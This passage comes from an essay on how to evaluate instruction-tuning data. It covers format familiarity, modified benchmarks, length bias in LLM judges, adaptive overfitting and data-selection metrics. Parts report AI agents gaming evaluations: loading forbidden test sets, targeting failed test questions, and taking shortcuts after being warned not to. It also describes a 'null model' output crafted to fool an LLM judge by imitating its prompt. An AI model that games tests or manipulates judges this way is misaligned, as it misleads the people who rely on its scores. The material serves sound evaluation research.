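The practice set P is the same for every dataset D. The baseline needs it too, so the team also trains a copy of the base model f0 on P alone.

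Suppose dataset A teaches a model to format its answers so that the scoring program can read them, and dataset B teaches it the subject. On a test of 100 questions, the model trained on A can solve 50 and puts 90% of those answers in readable form, so it scores 45. The model trained on B can solve 60 but puts only 60% of those answers in readable form, so it scores 36. If further training raises the readable share to 95% for both models and teaches them nothing else, the model trained on A scores 47.5 and the model trained on B scores 57. Dataset B is therefore the better choice for anyone who plans further training.

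Practice that also teaches the subject can erase this difference. If P contains 600,000 worked maths problems and each candidate dataset has 10,000, P will probably teach most of what the better candidate taught, and both models might then solve 65 questions. Their corrected scores would be equal, even though one dataset taught far more maths than the other. That result would be correct for a developer who plans to train on P anyway, but badly wrong for one who has only the 10,000 problems.

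The correction can also discount something users want. Instruction tuning is largely meant to get a base model to answer in a usable form, and ordinary users don't give a model a few thousand practice questions before asking for help. If an application needs valid forms or one-word labels, a dataset that teaches a model to produce them is useful. Zhang and colleagues keep the ordinary test for this reason, as a measure of whether a model is ready for use. For instruction data, it makes sense to report both scores and say which decision each one is for.

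To correct for format without teaching the subject, a team can take practice questions from other subjects. For example, a team evaluating a law dataset could train its models on multiple-choice questions about geography. The 2024 experiments provide some support for this, since training on the practice set intended for MMLU also removed the newer models' advantage on the rewritten ARC and HellaSwag. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that it matters more for practice data to resemble the task than the particular test. But their practice set was large and covered several subjects, so it may have taught some content as well.

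It is best to vary the amount of practice, say from 100 examples to 1,000 and then 10,000. A lead that disappears after 100 geography questions almost certainly came from familiarity with the form of the test. If a lead disappears only after 10,000 law questions, the practice may have taught the same law as the dataset. Too little practice, however, leaves some of the difference in test familiarity, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that a fair comparison generally takes a considerable amount.

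Changing the test takes less compute than retraining the models. Scoring each model on the same questions in both multiple-choice and cloze form would show whether one dataset's advantage appears in only one format. This works for questions with short answers but is of little use when the answer is an essay or a computer program.

Practice may also help teams that rely on proxy models. On MMLU, models trained with less than about 10²² arithmetic operations mostly guess, so their scores are little help in judging their training data. In the 2024 experiments, 64,000 practice examples lowered that threshold to about 6 × 10²⁰. Small models might therefore be useful for ranking datasets after some practice, though the experiments compared models and didn't test this.

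### Changing the tasks instead of the training

Another way to separate ability from familiarity is to alter the test. If a model can do a kind of task, a small change should not matter much. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, applies this idea to coding agents. It starts from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks in real open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the DeepSWE tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never submitted to the projects, which limits the chance of leaks. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by asking for lowercase filenames, and adapts the reference solutions and tests to match.

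*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in November 2026 with two models. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop in points | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8 | 62.5 | 13.3 | 82% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8 | 68.0 | 15.8 | 81% |

Each model made four attempts at every original task and two at every modified one. Chance variation between attempts gives each drop a standard error of at most about four points, so both drops are real for these 89 tasks. The 2.5-point difference between the drops could easily be luck. Kimi stays ahead on the modified tasks.

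The replication presents the drops as a sign that the models are overfitted to familiar tasks, but it reports no check on whether the modified tasks are harder. An added requirement gives a model another chance to fail. If each modification amounted to an extra step that either model got right about 82% of the time, the results would be almost exactly the same as these, even if familiarity had no effect. The nearly equal shares in the last column fit that explanation, but they would also fit if both models were equally familiar with the original tasks, so the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

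Rating what each task demands could help check whether modified tasks are harder than the originals. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) introduces 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, each running from 0 to 5 and above. A language model rates each task on these scales. The "volume" scale covers added requirements, such as putting ten easy sums into one question, which makes it harder to get everything right even though no single sum is more difficult. If the modified tasks had the same ratings for volume and reasoning as the originals, extra difficulty would be a less likely explanation for a difference in scores. The ratings for atypicality, meaning how unusual a task is, should not be matched, because modified tasks are supposed to be less familiar and matching would remove the effect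 under study.

A control model would give more direct evidence. If a model finished training before DeepSWE appeared, its score should fall only because the modified tasks are harder. If it dropped 12 points and Kimi dropped 15.8, familiarity would account for only about 4 points of Kimi's drop. The control needs a similar score on the original tasks, because the score of a model that fails nearly all of them can barely fall. The makers of a new benchmark could do better by writing two versions of each task together and choosing at random which one to publish. Any difference in difficulty would average out over enough tasks, so a later gap between the public and private versions would point to familiarity.

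Failed attempts may also be informative. If a program fails the new tests but passes the old ones, the agent has solved the original task, perhaps from habit or perhaps because it overlooked the change. In a study that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task's instructions to contradict a rule from its hidden tests, and found that Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old rule, which greater difficulty doesn't explain well.

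The extra difficulty of modified tasks is less of a problem when comparing datasets. Suppose two copies of one base model are trained on different datasets, then score 60 and 58 on the original tasks and 50 and 56 on the modified ones. Both copies faced the same modifications, so the added difficulty alone doesn't explain why the first copy's score fell further. The first dataset's lead probably came from fitting the original test. The MaxxBench figures concern finished models and don't include such an experiment. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites related evidence from Shibaev and colleagues, who found that optimising for one coding benchmark transferred only to a limited extent to other evaluations. It adds that differences in the type of code change the benchmarks require don't by themselves establish why transfer was limited.

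### Judges that like long answers

Much instruction data teaches open-ended tasks, such as writing a letter, that have no answer key. Developers therefore often show an LLM judge two answers to the same instruction, one from the model under test and one from a reference model, and ask which is better. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. When a model trained on a new dataset has a higher win rate, developers often take this as proof that the dataset is good.

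LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked one model to be either brief or wordy. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark was 22.9% when brief and 64.3% when wordy. A model trained on long responses learns to write them, so it can win such a comparison whether or not the extra text is useful. Headings, lists and a confident tone can have a similar effect.

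To correct for length, they fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices from the two competitors, the instruction and the difference in length, then calculate what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. This narrowed the range of win rates between the brief and wordy versions to 41.9–51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction deals only with length and, as with practice before testing, may remove a real advantage, since some questions are better answered at length.

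*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "null model" that returns the same text whatever the instruction. The text imitates the layout of the judge's own prompt, so the judge misidentifies which answer it is grading. An automatic search, using instructions from outside the benchmark, made the text more effective. The null model achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, so correcting for length did not prevent this kind of cheating.

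Ordinary instruction data is very unlikely to teach a model to produce such a text by accident, and a judge from 2024 is a poor guide to how easily a current one can be fooled. But the experiment shows that a high win rate is possible without any useful answer. A team can test its own judge with little effort by entering a few competitors that give the same answer to every question, including one whose answer imitates the judge's prompt.

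### When one model writes, filters and grades

A judge may also favour data written by a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *Preference Leakage*. They had different language models write training responses, trained smaller "student" models on each set, and then had the same language models judge the students. Each judge tended to favour the students trained on its own responses. The bias was clear when writer and judge were the same model or one had been trained on the other's output, and much weaker when they belonged to different model series from the same company.

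People often use one strong model for the whole process because it is convenient and the model is good at each job. Suppose such a model writes four answers to each of 10,000 instructions, all equally correct and useful. Half of the answers begin by restating the question, a habit that makes no difference to the user but that the model scores slightly higher. The same model then filters the answers, keeping the highest-scoring one from each set of four. In 15 sets out of 16, at least one answer has the habit, so about 94% of the selected answers have it, compared with 50% of a random selection.

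One student now trains on the selected answers and another on random ones, and each learns to restate the question as often as the answers in its data do. The strong model then judges their replies, which are again equally good. In 47% of comparisons only the first student restates the question, and it wins. In another 3% only the second does, and the second wins. The rest are ties, which the judge splits evenly, so the first student wins 72% of the time. The team would probably report that careful filtering had improved the data, though the filter selected only for what the judge prefers. Using new instructions in the final test would not change this result.

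An unrelated judge would put the two students level at 50% if it has no preference for restated questions, but would repeat the 72% if it shares that preference. Changing judges therefore helps with the peculiarities of one model but not with preferences that most models share, such as the one for longer answers. It can also be hard to tell whether two models are unrelated, because developers often train on other models' output and don't always disclose it.

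When two datasets come from different writers, a team can have both writers judge the students trained on them. Suppose the first writer's student wins 60% of comparisons when the first writer judges, and 40% when the second does. Each judge favors its own student by the same margin, so the results aren't good evidence that either dataset is better. If the first student won 55% under the second judge instead, its lead would be much more credible.

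Scoring checkable answers doesn't depend on a judge's taste. A program can compare a number with the correct result, run code against tests or count whether a summary has the requested three sentences. The null model would fail almost all such checks, and restating the question would get no credit. Scores from judges and from programs can differ widely. Training on the instruction data that Ivison and colleagues selected with Arena Hard questions gave very good results on AlpacaEval, where a judge decides, but bad ones on SQuAD, where a program compares the answer with the correct words.

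Such checks bring back the problem of format, because a program may reject a correct answer that is in the wrong place. They also can't show whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so tasks of that kind will still need a judge. The team should name the models that wrote, filtered and graded the data, so that readers can see whether any model did more than one of these jobs.

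## Keeping some benchmarks out of the decisions

Choosing datasets by their benchmark scores gradually fits the data to the test, so a team's best score may be too high even if the team has removed every leaked question, allowed for format and used an unrelated judge. The usual protection is a held-out benchmark, which the team doesn't use to choose datasets.

### The best of fifty equal datasets

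With the twenty equal datasets, luck raised the best score by about nine points on a test of 100 questions. Suppose a team instead compares 50 equally good datasets on 1,000 questions, and a model trained on any of them would answer half of all possible questions correctly. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. The highest of 50 independent scores is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring dataset will look about 3.6 points better than it is.

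In practice the errors aren't independent, because all the models answer the same questions. If the test happens to contain many easy ones, every score goes up, and luck of that kind can't decide the winner. Let σ be the standard error of one score and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two models. The winner of 50 then looks too good by about

2.25 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, the square root is one half, so the inflation falls to 1.8 points. For models that are right half the time, this correlation means that any two of them are both right or both wrong on 87.5% of the questions, compared with 50% if their answers were unrelated. A team can calculate this rate of agreement from its own results.

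| Questions in the test | Standard error of one score | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | about 20 | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 14,042 (the length of MMLU) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A longer test reduces this inflation, but not the part of the run-to-run noise that comes from training.

The datasets usually do differ. Suppose their true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the errors are independent. The winner will then score about 5 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be real. The team was right to choose by score, because it got a better dataset, but reporting the whole 5 points would overstate the gain.

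In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 examples at random from a pool of 665,000 instructions about images, trained a model on them, and repeated this ten times. The average score over eight benchmarks was 31.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the best was 32.5. Someone who tried ten selection rules that were no better than random selection could therefore have reported a gain of 0.6 points by presenting only the best result.

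### What a series of scores gives away

The danger grows when each attempt depends on earlier scores, a practice statisticians call adaptive analysis. Suppose someone submits 50 lists of random guesses to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and learns only the score of each list. They keep every list that scored above half and reverse every answer in the lists that scored below half. Each list is now right on about 51.3% of these questions. If they then answer each question by majority vote among the lists, they will score about 57% on this test, but they would still get 50% on new questions. With 500 lists, the majority vote would score about 71% on the test, whereas the best single list would score about 55%.

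*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) states that for yes-or-no questions, the worst-case inflation grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of scores revealed and n is the number of questions. Picking the best of k fixed candidates inflates the score much more slowly, roughly as √(log k / n). The paper also proves that the maximum inflation is smaller when questions have more possible answers, because a score then reveals less about which answer is right.

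A data team can't set its model's answers one by one, so it will do less damage than this. But it may well try 50 small filters, keep every one that raises the score and combine them, which is a weaker form of the same procedure.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2015, which Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains using machine-learning competitions as an example. The analyst can use the training set freely but can query the held-out set only through a program, which computes each result on both sets. If the two results nearly agree, the program returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, and it gives only a limited number of these answers.

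*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler method of the same name for competition leaderboards. The method shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The person with 50 random lists would learn very little, because few lists would beat the best so far by enough, and the rest would all get the same reply. The paper also gives a version that sets the margin automatically.

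The Ladder's guaranteed error is proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of attempts and n is the number of questions. More attempts barely increase the error, but halving it takes about eight times as many questions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improves the rate to about 1/n^0.4, and notes that no method can get below √(log k / n), even when nobody adapts to earlier scores. For 1,000 questions and 50 attempts, the Ladder's formula gives about 0.22, or 22 points, before any constant factor, which is too loose to be useful as a number. Ignoring gains smaller than the known noise is still a good habit, because a team that does so will fit its decisions much less to the accidents of its test.

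### Why the old image benchmarks held up

The main reply to this worry is that the worst case has rarely happened. For years researchers tuned image classifiers against the same public test sets, and the resulting rankings turned out to be sound. Moritz Hardt, one of the Ladder's inventors, makes this point in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay that introduces his book of the same name. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, yet its ranking of popular models mostly matches the ranking on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images meant to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

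Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on a new ImageNet test set collected by the original procedure. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, cites this drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the old scores. But the researchers who collected the new test set attributed the drop to slightly harder images. Models that had gained on the old test gained even more on the new one, and those gains should have shrunk if they had come from fitting the old test.

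Competitions provide similar evidence. In contests on the platform Kaggle, entrants see their scores on one test set throughout, and a second set, used only once, decides the winner. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the rankings from the two sets in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Hardt doubts that language-model benchmarks are as reliable. Models have had different amounts of training on the tested tasks, and a ranking that combines many tasks can be unstable. Adding a few weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order at the top. Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, describes him as believing that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

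The famous image models often differed by several points, but two versions of a dataset may differ by less than one, so noise can easily change which version scores higher. The ranking can also change for reasons other than noise, as it did when BETR targeted ten benchmarks and came last on 39 others. Teams that publish a dataset also usually advertise the size of its gain, but the sizes of gains didn't replicate even for images.

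### How much selection adds in practice

Roth measured several kinds of leak on 2,047 tabular datasets, in which each row describes a case and a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome. He ran a correct and a faulty procedure on each dataset and compared their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

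Textbooks warn against letting test rows influence preprocessing, for example by using them to rescale a column. In nine experiments, such mistakes never raised the average AUC by more than 0.005. Trying ten model configurations on the test data and keeping the best raised AUC by 0.040 on average, and AUC rose in 92% of the datasets. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) likewise found almost no effect from using test rows to rescale columns or fill in missing values, while leaks that used test answers or copied test rows into the training data added 0.015 to 0.024. The paper didn't test choosing the best of several models.

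Some of Roth's 0.040 is real gain, because his correct procedure picked one configuration at random, and choosing the best of ten often finds a better model. To separate real gain from luck, he also trained the same model with ten random seeds and kept the best run. Any gain from that selection should be luck.

| Rows in the dataset | Gain from the best of ten configurations | Gain from the best of ten seeds |
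|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

Luck could account for nearly the whole gain from choosing a configuration with 2,000 rows, but most of the gain is real with 10,000. Roth's estimate of these shares assumes that luck affects seeds and configurations equally. His baseline also has an unexplained problem. The faulty procedure should have matched the correct procedure when there was only one configuration to choose from, but its AUC was 0.021 lower on average, a difference far too consistent across 2,047 datasets to be chance. So the 0.040 is only a rough figure.

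Roth leaves open whether his results hold for text. Keeping the highest of several noisy scores will inflate the result there too, because the arithmetic is the same, but the amount will depend on the test and on how similar the candidates are. His finding about large datasets is less reassuring for instruction data, where a real advantage on a benchmark may be worth nothing to users. In his experiments, a real advantage on the test rows is also an advantage on new rows from the same source.

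### Agents that choose data for a score

AI agents can now choose data, train a model, read the score and try again without help, which makes a long series of comparisons easy to run. Kang and colleagues gave several agents ten attempts each at choosing 10,000 examples from the pool of image instructions. After every attempt the agent saw its scores on the eight benchmarks, and the result of a session was its best score on the same eight. The evaluation is therefore circular, even though a check for copied test questions preceded every run.

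The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, averaged 33.7, which is 1.8 points above the average random selection. It is only 1.2 points above the best of ten random selections, a fairer comparison because the agent also had ten attempts. That lead is too large to be only luck, but some of the steps towards it may have been luck. In one session, the last two changes the agent kept were small shifts in the mix of sources. They raised the score from 33.63 to 33.70 and then to 33.74, gains much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.3 among random selections.

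Kang and colleagues also report that results kept improving as sessions grew from 10 to 50 attempts. But the best score in a session can't fall with more attempts, and random selections alone would raise it by about 0.2 points between the tenth attempt and the fiftieth. The experiment had no held-out benchmark to show how much of the improvement would carry over to other benchmarks, though Kang and colleagues recommend held-out evaluation for data that agents have chosen.

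Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) held some questions back in *ParetoRSI-Gym*. Over five rounds, their agents chose data for mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code, and saw detailed results on one set of questions. The final scores came from questions outside the agents' environment. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised the held-out average by 2.3 points, and the other two changed it by +0.6 and −0.3.

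The largest gain was in medicine, where the score rose from 23.7 to 38.5, but the base model often failed to end its answer with an option letter, so part of the gain came from better formatting. For every subject except code, the held-out questions came from another part of the same benchmark, so testing on them couldn't show whether the data merely suited that benchmark.

Even held-out scores become misleading if researchers pick the best of them afterwards. Wang and colleagues found which of the five rounds had the highest held-out score for each combination of agent, base model and subject. In 43 of 45 cases, the agent's own scores favoured a different round, and the difference averaged 2.0 points. They conclude that agents score lower because they must submit one model for all subjects. But if all five rounds had been equally good, chance would have produced such a mismatch in about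 36 of the 45 cases, so some of the 2.0 points is probably luck.

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) made the benchmark the explicit goal in *PostTrainBench*. They gave each agent a small base model, one target benchmark and ten hours on a single processor. The best agent averaged 23.2%, far below the 51.1% of the official instruction-tuned versions. Yet on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, one agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for the version Google had trained for many uses. Anyone who judged the two sets of training data by BFCL would choose the agent's, although Rank and colleagues say the resulting model is probably less general.

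The rules forbade training on test questions, but an automatic judge flagged 23 cases of contamination by five agents. Some agents loaded the test set directly. BFCL's test questions are in a split labelled "train", the same labelling problem that misled the makers of QA-base. One agent looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. A search for copied text could easily miss such examples.

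These agents date from early 2026, and researchers have since built systems specifically to score well on *PostTrainBench*. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several that raise scores by organising the agent's work, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares another system with twelve others, including newer general-purpose agents.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents take shortcuts that raise the visible score but fail on hidden data. In one of its three tasks, customers or devices from the training data reappear in the public test, so an agent can look up their past results instead of learning to predict. The hidden test contains only new customers or devices. Judges classed 57.1% of the runs by seven agents as using such shortcuts. Warning agents against them reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The tasks use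 tables, so the rate may be different for instruction data, but telling an agent not to overfit is no substitute for a test it can't access.

### A protocol with numbers

Suppose a company wants a model that helps office staff with letters, spreadsheets and long documents. It can train on 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000. Before training anything, the team writes down this purpose and decides that a two-point lead over a model trained on randomly chosen examples would justify the work. It chooses three development benchmarks, with 2,000 questions in all, which it may use as often as it likes. A colleague who takes no part in choosing the data keeps three other benchmarks, also with 2,000 questions in all, which come from different authors and use different formats. The team screens the pool for questions leaked from either group.

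The team then tries 40 ways of selecting the data, trains one model on each selection and scores it on the development benchmarks. The best selection scores 57.0. For comparison, the team also trains models on five random selections of the same size from the same pool, and these average 52.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The best of 40 random selections would score about 54.2, so the 57.0 is probably not just luck. When the team trains on the best selection again with five new seeds, the average is 55.4, which suggests that luck in training had added about 1.6 points to the first score. The selection may also happen to suit these particular development questions, and new seeds can't correct for that because the questions are the same.

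The team now stops changing the data, the training settings and the scoring rules. The colleague then runs the held-out benchmarks once on the five models trained on the chosen data and the five trained on random data. Meanwhile, office staff who have not seen the training data write 400 new tasks with checkable answers, based on their recent work. These tasks didn't exist when the data was chosen, so nobody could have chosen the data to suit them.

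| Test | Random data | Chosen data | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development benchmarks, winning run | 52.0 | 57.0 | 5.0 |
| Development benchmarks, five new seeds | 52.0 | 55.4 | 3.4 |
| Held-out benchmarks | 48.6 | 50.7 | 2.1 |
| Fresh tasks | 44.5 | 46.0 | 1.5 |

The team should advertise the held-out lead of 2.1 points. If training runs vary by about one point and the models' answers correlate at 0.75, this lead has a standard error of roughly 1 point, so the true value could be close to zero or as high as four. The lead on the fresh tasks is consistent with the held-out result, but its standard error is almost 2 points, and 400 tasks are too few to confirm it. These results don't show whether the lead fell from 3.4 to 2.1 because of luck in the development questions, because the data suits those benchmarks in particular, or because the held-out benchmarks are harder to improve on.

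If the held-out lead had been 0.3, the team would have been tempted to adjust the data and score it again. It can do that, but the held-out benchmarks then become development benchmarks, and the next claim needs new held-out benchmarks. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, which treats test data as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. Under that rule, a team can't count on reusing a held-out set after sending its questions to another company's model for grading.

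A published claim about the dataset should include:

- the intended use, the base model, the training settings and the amount of data;
- the benchmarks that guided decisions, the held-out benchmarks, and the date on which someone first scored a model on them;
- the number of datasets, settings and seeds that people or agents tried, including abandoned runs;
- the average and spread of the random selections;
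- every score from the final comparison, including the benchmarks on which the chosen data did worse.

Readers need to know how many candidates were tried to judge the result, but this number is easy to leave out. If the candidates are equally good, the highest score is on average about 1.2 standard errors above the true value with five candidates, about 2.25 with 50 and about 3 with 500.

### When held-out benchmarks are too similar

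A held-out benchmark can't expose misleading gains that come from features it shares with the development benchmarks, such as question format. Suppose a dataset gains four points in development: one from better knowledge, two from practice with lettered options and one from luck. A held-out test with lettered options would still show a three-point gain, while a test with open answers might show only one point. Many benchmarks share formats, sources and even authors, so five of them may provide little more evidence than two. It is better to hold out those that differ most from the development benchmarks, provided they still test what users need.

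Selection also happens between teams. If 30 teams each use the same held-out benchmark once and only the team with the best score publishes, the published result is the best of 30, even though every team followed the rules. A team's record of its own comparisons can't correct for this, but a new test by someone else can.

Keeping a benchmark secret doesn't keep it useful forever. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation in 60 language benchmarks. They define a benchmark as saturated when the leading models score near the top of the observed range and the differences between them are too small to distinguish from noise. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the benchmarks. There was no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four were private, far too few to rule out a substantial benefit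 from secrecy.

Saturation also differs from leakage, since models can reach the top of a secret test by learning to do the task. Like leakage, though, it makes datasets hard to compare, because a test that nearly every model passes can't show which data is better. Akhtar and colleagues found that saturation was more closely related to a benchmark's age and length. Longer tests were less saturated, partly because the researchers' measure treats the same gap in scores as more meaningful when a test has more questions. They recommend adding new questions regularly and deciding in advance when to retire a benchmark.

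## Scoring instruction data before training

The company in the last example had to train fifty models to choose 10,000 examples and measure the effect of that choice. Training-free metrics are meant to avoid most of that work. A team computes them before training, then trains only on the datasets or examples that score best. Most of these metrics score one example at a time, and a dataset's score is the average over its examples. That average ignores duplicates, which is the same fault Xie found in scoring documents one at a time.

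### Ratings from a judge

The most direct method is to ask a strong language model to rate each example. AlpaGasus (2023) had ChatGPT rate the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca instruction dataset out of five, and trained a model on the roughly 9,000 that scored 4.5 or more. *Closing the Data Loop* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small OpenAI model to rate each example for relevance, correctness, coherence, completeness, clarity and meaningfulness, and averages the ratings. Because of the averaging, a clear but wrong answer can score as well as a correct but muddled one.

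Rating millions of examples with a large model is expensive. DEITA, also from 2023, trains two smaller models to imitate ChatGPT's ratings, one for the complexity of the instruction and one for the quality of the response. It multiplies the two scores, ranks the examples by the result, and works down the list, skipping any example too similar to one already chosen. With either method, the selected data reflects the judge's preferences as well as its assessment of quality, as with the model that favoured restated questions.

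### Difficulty as a ratio of losses

Instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, measures how much the instruction helps a model to predict the response. A model's loss on a response is low when the model gave its tokens high probabilities. IFD divides the loss with the instruction by the loss without it:

IFD = L(response | instruction) / L(response)

Suppose an instruction asks for the capital of France, and the loss on the response falls from 2.0 without the instruction to 0.4 with it. The IFD is the ratio of the two losses, 0.2, so the model can already get from this instruction to this response. Another instruction asks for a limerick about a tax inspector. The loss falls only from 3.0 to 2.7, so the IFD is 0.9. Someone selecting data by IFD would keep the limerick because the model has more to learn from it. They would usually discard examples above 1, because the instruction made the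 response harder to predict and the two probably don't belong together. But a ratio of 0.9 could come from either a demanding task or a response that only loosely fits its instruction.

Two teams could also both select by "IFD" and keep different examples because they use different formulas. Gao and colleagues divide perplexities instead of losses. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so their version depends on the difference between the two losses. If the loss falls from 4 to 3 on example A and from 1 to 0.6 on example B, A is harder by the ratio of losses (0.75 against 0.60), but B is harder by the ratio of perplexities (0.67 against 0.37).

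### Length and variety

Measuring length requires only counting tokens. Response ratio is the number of tokens in the response divided by the number in the prompt. A 40-token prompt with a 20-token response has a ratio of 0.5, while a 400-token film review with the one-word response "positive" has a ratio of about 0.0025.

Diversity is a property of a whole dataset. The Vendi score starts from a table of the similarities between all n examples, where each example has a similarity of 1 with itself. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1, and the score is

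V = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The result is roughly the number of different examples in the dataset. Four copies of one example score 1, two copies each of two unrelated examples score 2, and four unrelated examples score 4. The score doesn't depend on whether the variety is useful, so adding Portuguese tax law to a collection of algebra problems would raise it.

### Distance from a reference dataset

Liang and colleagues propose a metric that does take the subject into account. For each subject they choose a reference dataset, and they prefer candidates whose examples resemble it. An embedding model turns 5,000 examples from each dataset into lists of numbers. The similarity of two examples x and y is then

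k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, between datasets A and B follows from three averages:

MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

If the two datasets have the same distribution, examples from A are as similar to those from B as to each other, and the MMD is zero apart from sampling error. If the average similarity is 0.8 within A, 0.7 within B and 0.6 between them, MMD² is 0.3 and the MMD is about 0.55. Liang and colleagues negate the MMD so that a higher number means a closer match, and call the result the Distributional Alignment Score. Computing it takes about five minutes per dataset.

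The idea comes from a theorem about models trained on one kind of data and used on another. A model's error on the new data is at most its error on the training data plus the distance between the two kinds of data, plus some further terms. This is only an upper limit, so a training dataset closer to the new data can still produce a worse model than a more distant one. Liang and colleagues say the theorem doesn't prove gains for language models.

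Applying the theorem literally would mean measuring the distance from each candidate to the benchmark's test questions. They avoid this because test data would then influence the choice of training data, which they regard as contamination. They use the reference dataset instead. It should represent the subject, come from a well-established public source, and share no examples with the candidates or the tests.

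The reference can substitute for the test only if the two are close. A candidate's distance from the test is at most its distance from the reference plus the reference's distance from the test. Suppose the reference is 0.2 from the test, candidate A is 0.2 from the reference and candidate B is 0.3 from it. Then A is between 0 and 0.4 from the test and B is between 0.1 and 0.5, so B may be closer to the test.

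### Response ratio in bins of equal size

A metric that favours long examples can look good simply because it selects more text. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, removed this advantage. They scored the examples in two older instruction collections, Natural Instructions and FLAN, by four metrics: total length, response ratio, "alignment" (how similar prompt and response are in meaning) and "semantic density" (how rare the words of the response are). For each metric, they sorted each collection by score and cut it into three bins with about the same number of tokens. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each bin, for a total of 48 runs.

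They judged each run mainly by perplexity on validation examples from the same collection. For Natural Instructions, these examples came from tasks absent from the training data. Response ratio was the most consistent predictor, and it had the widest gap between its top bin and the others. Claude Sonnet 5 also graded the models' answers to 100 validation tasks from 1 to 10, but the grades barely differed between bins.

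Alignment worked well on Natural Instructions, where the top bin gave the lowest perplexity, but on FLAN the middle bin did best. To find out why, Necula and colleagues checked which bins contained the examples with the highest response ratios.

| Alignment bin | Natural Instructions | FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 18.9% | 30.9% |
| Middle | 32.4% | 49.2% |
| Highest | 48.7% | 20.0% |

In each collection, the alignment bin with the most high-ratio examples was also the best to train on. This suggested that response ratio explained alignment's apparent effect, so Necula and colleagues tested the idea with another 24 runs. When they removed the high-ratio examples from FLAN and sorted the rest by alignment again, the middle bin lost its advantage with Qwen. When they instead removed the examples with high alignment, the results for response ratio hardly changed. Response ratio doesn't explain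 the results for semantic density, whose top bin held 52.5% of FLAN's high-ratio examples but didn't give the lowest perplexity.

Response ratio measures how much of an example is answer text, which is a simpler property than "quality". The bins have equal numbers of tokens, but a model learns mainly from predicting responses, and the top bin contains far more response text. Going by the medians, the answer makes up about 36% of a typical FLAN example in the top bin and less than 3% in the others. In one high-ratio example, the task is to write a positive Yelp review, so the answer is a whole review, while in a low-ratio one the task is to name the sentiment of a given review. The result is useful to anyone paying for each token of training, but it doesn't show that a model learns more from the same amount of answer text when it comes from high-ratio examples.

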